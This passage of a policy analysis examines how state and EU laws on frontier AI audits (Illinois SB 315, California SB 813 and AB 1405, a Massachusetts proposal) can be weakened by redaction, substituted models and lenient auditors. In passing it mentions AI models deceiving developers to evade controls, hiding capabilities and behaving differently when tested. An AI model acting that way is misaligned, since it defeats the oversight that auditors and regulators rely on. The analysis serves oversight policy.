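The developer sends state officials the same kind of redacted report that it publishes. Officials may ask for access to the report, but they again see only a redacted version. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

A developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit. Many redactions will be legitimate, but the most alarming findings are also the easiest to justify redacting. If an auditor finds a simple way around a model's safeguards, for example, publishing it would be dangerous, but the attorney general would need to know about it.

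The bill exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected the state to obtain full reports sometimes. Giving officials the full report would therefore not make it public, which weakens the case for withholding it from them.

The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would need grounds for suing, and those might be in the redacted passages.

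### A substituted model

The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It doesn't say whether the model itself counts as material. The developer may restrict note-taking, copying and removing materials, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of documents. An auditor can reasonably argue that the model counts too, because nobody can verify a claim about how a model behaves without using it.

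Those restrictions can also make it harder for others to check the auditor's work later, because an auditor who could not copy the test logs may be unable to prove what they contained.

Even an auditor with access to the model need not confirm that it is the version customers use. The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem in 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a flaw in the model's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not "verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". This does not show that OpenAI misled anyone. But an Illinois auditor who arrived months later could find accurate records of tests on a configuration that OpenAI never released.

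SB 315 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides which changes are substantial, so it again sets its own rule. A narrow definition would let the developer change a model's safeguards after testing without reporting the change.

Incident reports may be the law's best defence against sham compliance. A developer must tell the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a developer kept reporting such incidents despite clean audits, the state would have evidence that the tests were missing something. But the state would depend on the developer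 to notice and report the incidents.

### Four levels of assurance

Supporters of SB 315 include AVERI, an auditing institute that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework was the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

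At level 1, auditors examine an AI system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the developer. Levels 2 and 3 each give auditors more access and require less trust in the developer than the level before. At level 4, auditors continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

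An outcome audit needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. A level 1 auditor could do a limited one with its own new test questions, provided that the developer supplied the right model. Level 2 would make it harder for a company to mislead the auditor about which model it supplied. Only the upper two levels could support an outcome audit of a developer suspected of cheating. Continuous access would also let auditors see how a model behaves in ordinary use, where there are fewer cues that suggest a test. But according to the paper, work is still needed to make the higher levels technically possible.

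SB 315 does not mention these levels. A yearly document review conducted under the developer's security rules would be near the bottom of the scale, or perhaps below it if the auditor never used the model.

Auditors can get a different result by using their own questions. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a US government evaluation of a DeepSeek model that was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did worse on tests that the evaluators had held back and committed to in advance. The evaluators didn't need DeepSeek's help because the model was free to download. For a closed model, a law would have to require the developer to give evaluators access.

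### California's two laws on auditors

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that are meant to ensure AI auditors are competent and independent. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

The first, SB 813, creates "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how it will grant and withdraw recognition, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an organisation can manage conflicts of interest and stay free of its client's control. As in Illinois, the client may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results.

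*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls this a voluntary framework. Developers may still use it because the law makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. This could lead more companies to commission audits, but it also makes a lenient audit more valuable to a company that expects to be sued.

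According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the law would have set up a state commission to publish both minimum standards and stricter ones for assessing AI models. Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicants qualify.

AB 1405 deals with individual audit firms. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law unless they are on a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires registered auditors to:

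- state what they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had;
- keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years;
- refuse to audit systems that they materially helped to design or run;
- let their own employees report misconduct to the authorities.

The duty to report gaps is particularly useful because an auditor who never saw the final version of a model would have to say so. The ten-year rule would also let an investigator retrace an old audit, which the Illinois restrictions on copying could make difficult. AB 1405 may not cover an audit of a Californian company under Illinois law, since "state law" presumably means California's.

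The agency may investigate a registered auditor when it receives a report of a violation, but the law does not require it to inspect audits on its own initiative. New York City also waited for complaints about hiring software, and found very little. A developer has no reason to complain about a lenient report, so the complaint would probably have to come from someone who works for the auditor.

### Outside tests in Massachusetts and the EU

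A proposal in Massachusetts would have evaluators test the models themselves. The state Senate passed it in July 2026 as Section 164 of an economic development bill (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The House version does not include it. Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a final text by early December, and the bill will lapse if they don't finish by 5 January 2027.

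The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of their models every four months, three times as often as Illinois's yearly audits. A model released at a random time would wait an average of two months for its first assessment under that schedule, compared with six months under a yearly one. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between February and September 2026, so a yearly audit might examine one model after two others had replaced it.

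The proposal has put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI. The developer would still choose and pay the evaluator, so it could pick a friendly one. But an evaluator who has to assess a model's risks could expose an empty framework, whereas an Illinois auditor can only check whether the developer follows the framework.

The European Union already has a version of this rule. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research notes. A developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk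 is acceptable.

The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make its own search fail by offering a low fee and a tight deadline. The EU has a safeguard that Illinois lacks. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, or have independent experts do it, when the company's documents are not enough to establish compliance. The office can therefore order a back-check by evaluators the company did not choose.

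| | Is an outside check compulsory? | What does the outsider examine? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, for large developers | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Yearly from 2028 |
| California | No | What the client commissions | No fixed schedule |
| Massachusetts proposal | Yes, for large developers | Catastrophic risks of the models | Every four months |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | Large-scale risks of the models | During the risk assessment before release |

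Congress may eventually replace some of these rules. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license verification organisations, which large developers would then hire. A revocable licence would give auditors something to lose besides a client. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

### Are there enough standards and auditors?

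Companies object that lawmakers are demanding audits before anyone knows how to do them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told the state's legislature that audits were costly and the audit industry was still developing. OpenAI has warned that the Massachusetts plan would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

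They have a point about standards. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which accountants have for company accounts but which hardly exist for frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes real advantages of outside assessment but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Without a standard, a lenient auditor can choose an easy method and nobody can show that it broke a rule.

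The objection has more force against the Massachusetts proposal than against the Illinois law. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether it raised a threshold after seeing a score, without a settled science of AI evaluation. Deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon is much harder. So the audits that are feasible now are mostly procedural, and a company can pass that kind of audit with sham compliance.

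Supporters reply that the field will grow once there is work for it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to build expertise. An article in Fortune (2026) supporting the proposed FRONTIER Act accepts that most safety experts work inside AI companies, but argues that technical talent is not what is missing. It predicts that trusted outside checks would also let insurers start covering catastrophic AI risks.

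METR's first Frontier Risk Report (2026) provides some evidence that deep access is practical. METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' reasoning. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the report. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer will publish the summary of its own audit. But the four companies took part in METR's tests voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could have declined.

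Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future AI auditors to accounting firms. The comparison is useful partly because accounting firms also depend on the companies they audit. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but SB 315 creates nothing similar. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet its independence rules by following those of their own profession. Those rules may help with conflicts of interest, but they won't help an accountant detect whether a model is hiding what it can do.

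A shortage of experts also makes independence harder to protect. *Trust but Verify* says California needs to strengthen its network of evaluators, and the paper's own contributors show how easily people in this field change employers. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third a California state agency. These moves are not improper, but an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to judge it leniently. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company they had audited until twelve months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while taking part in the audit.
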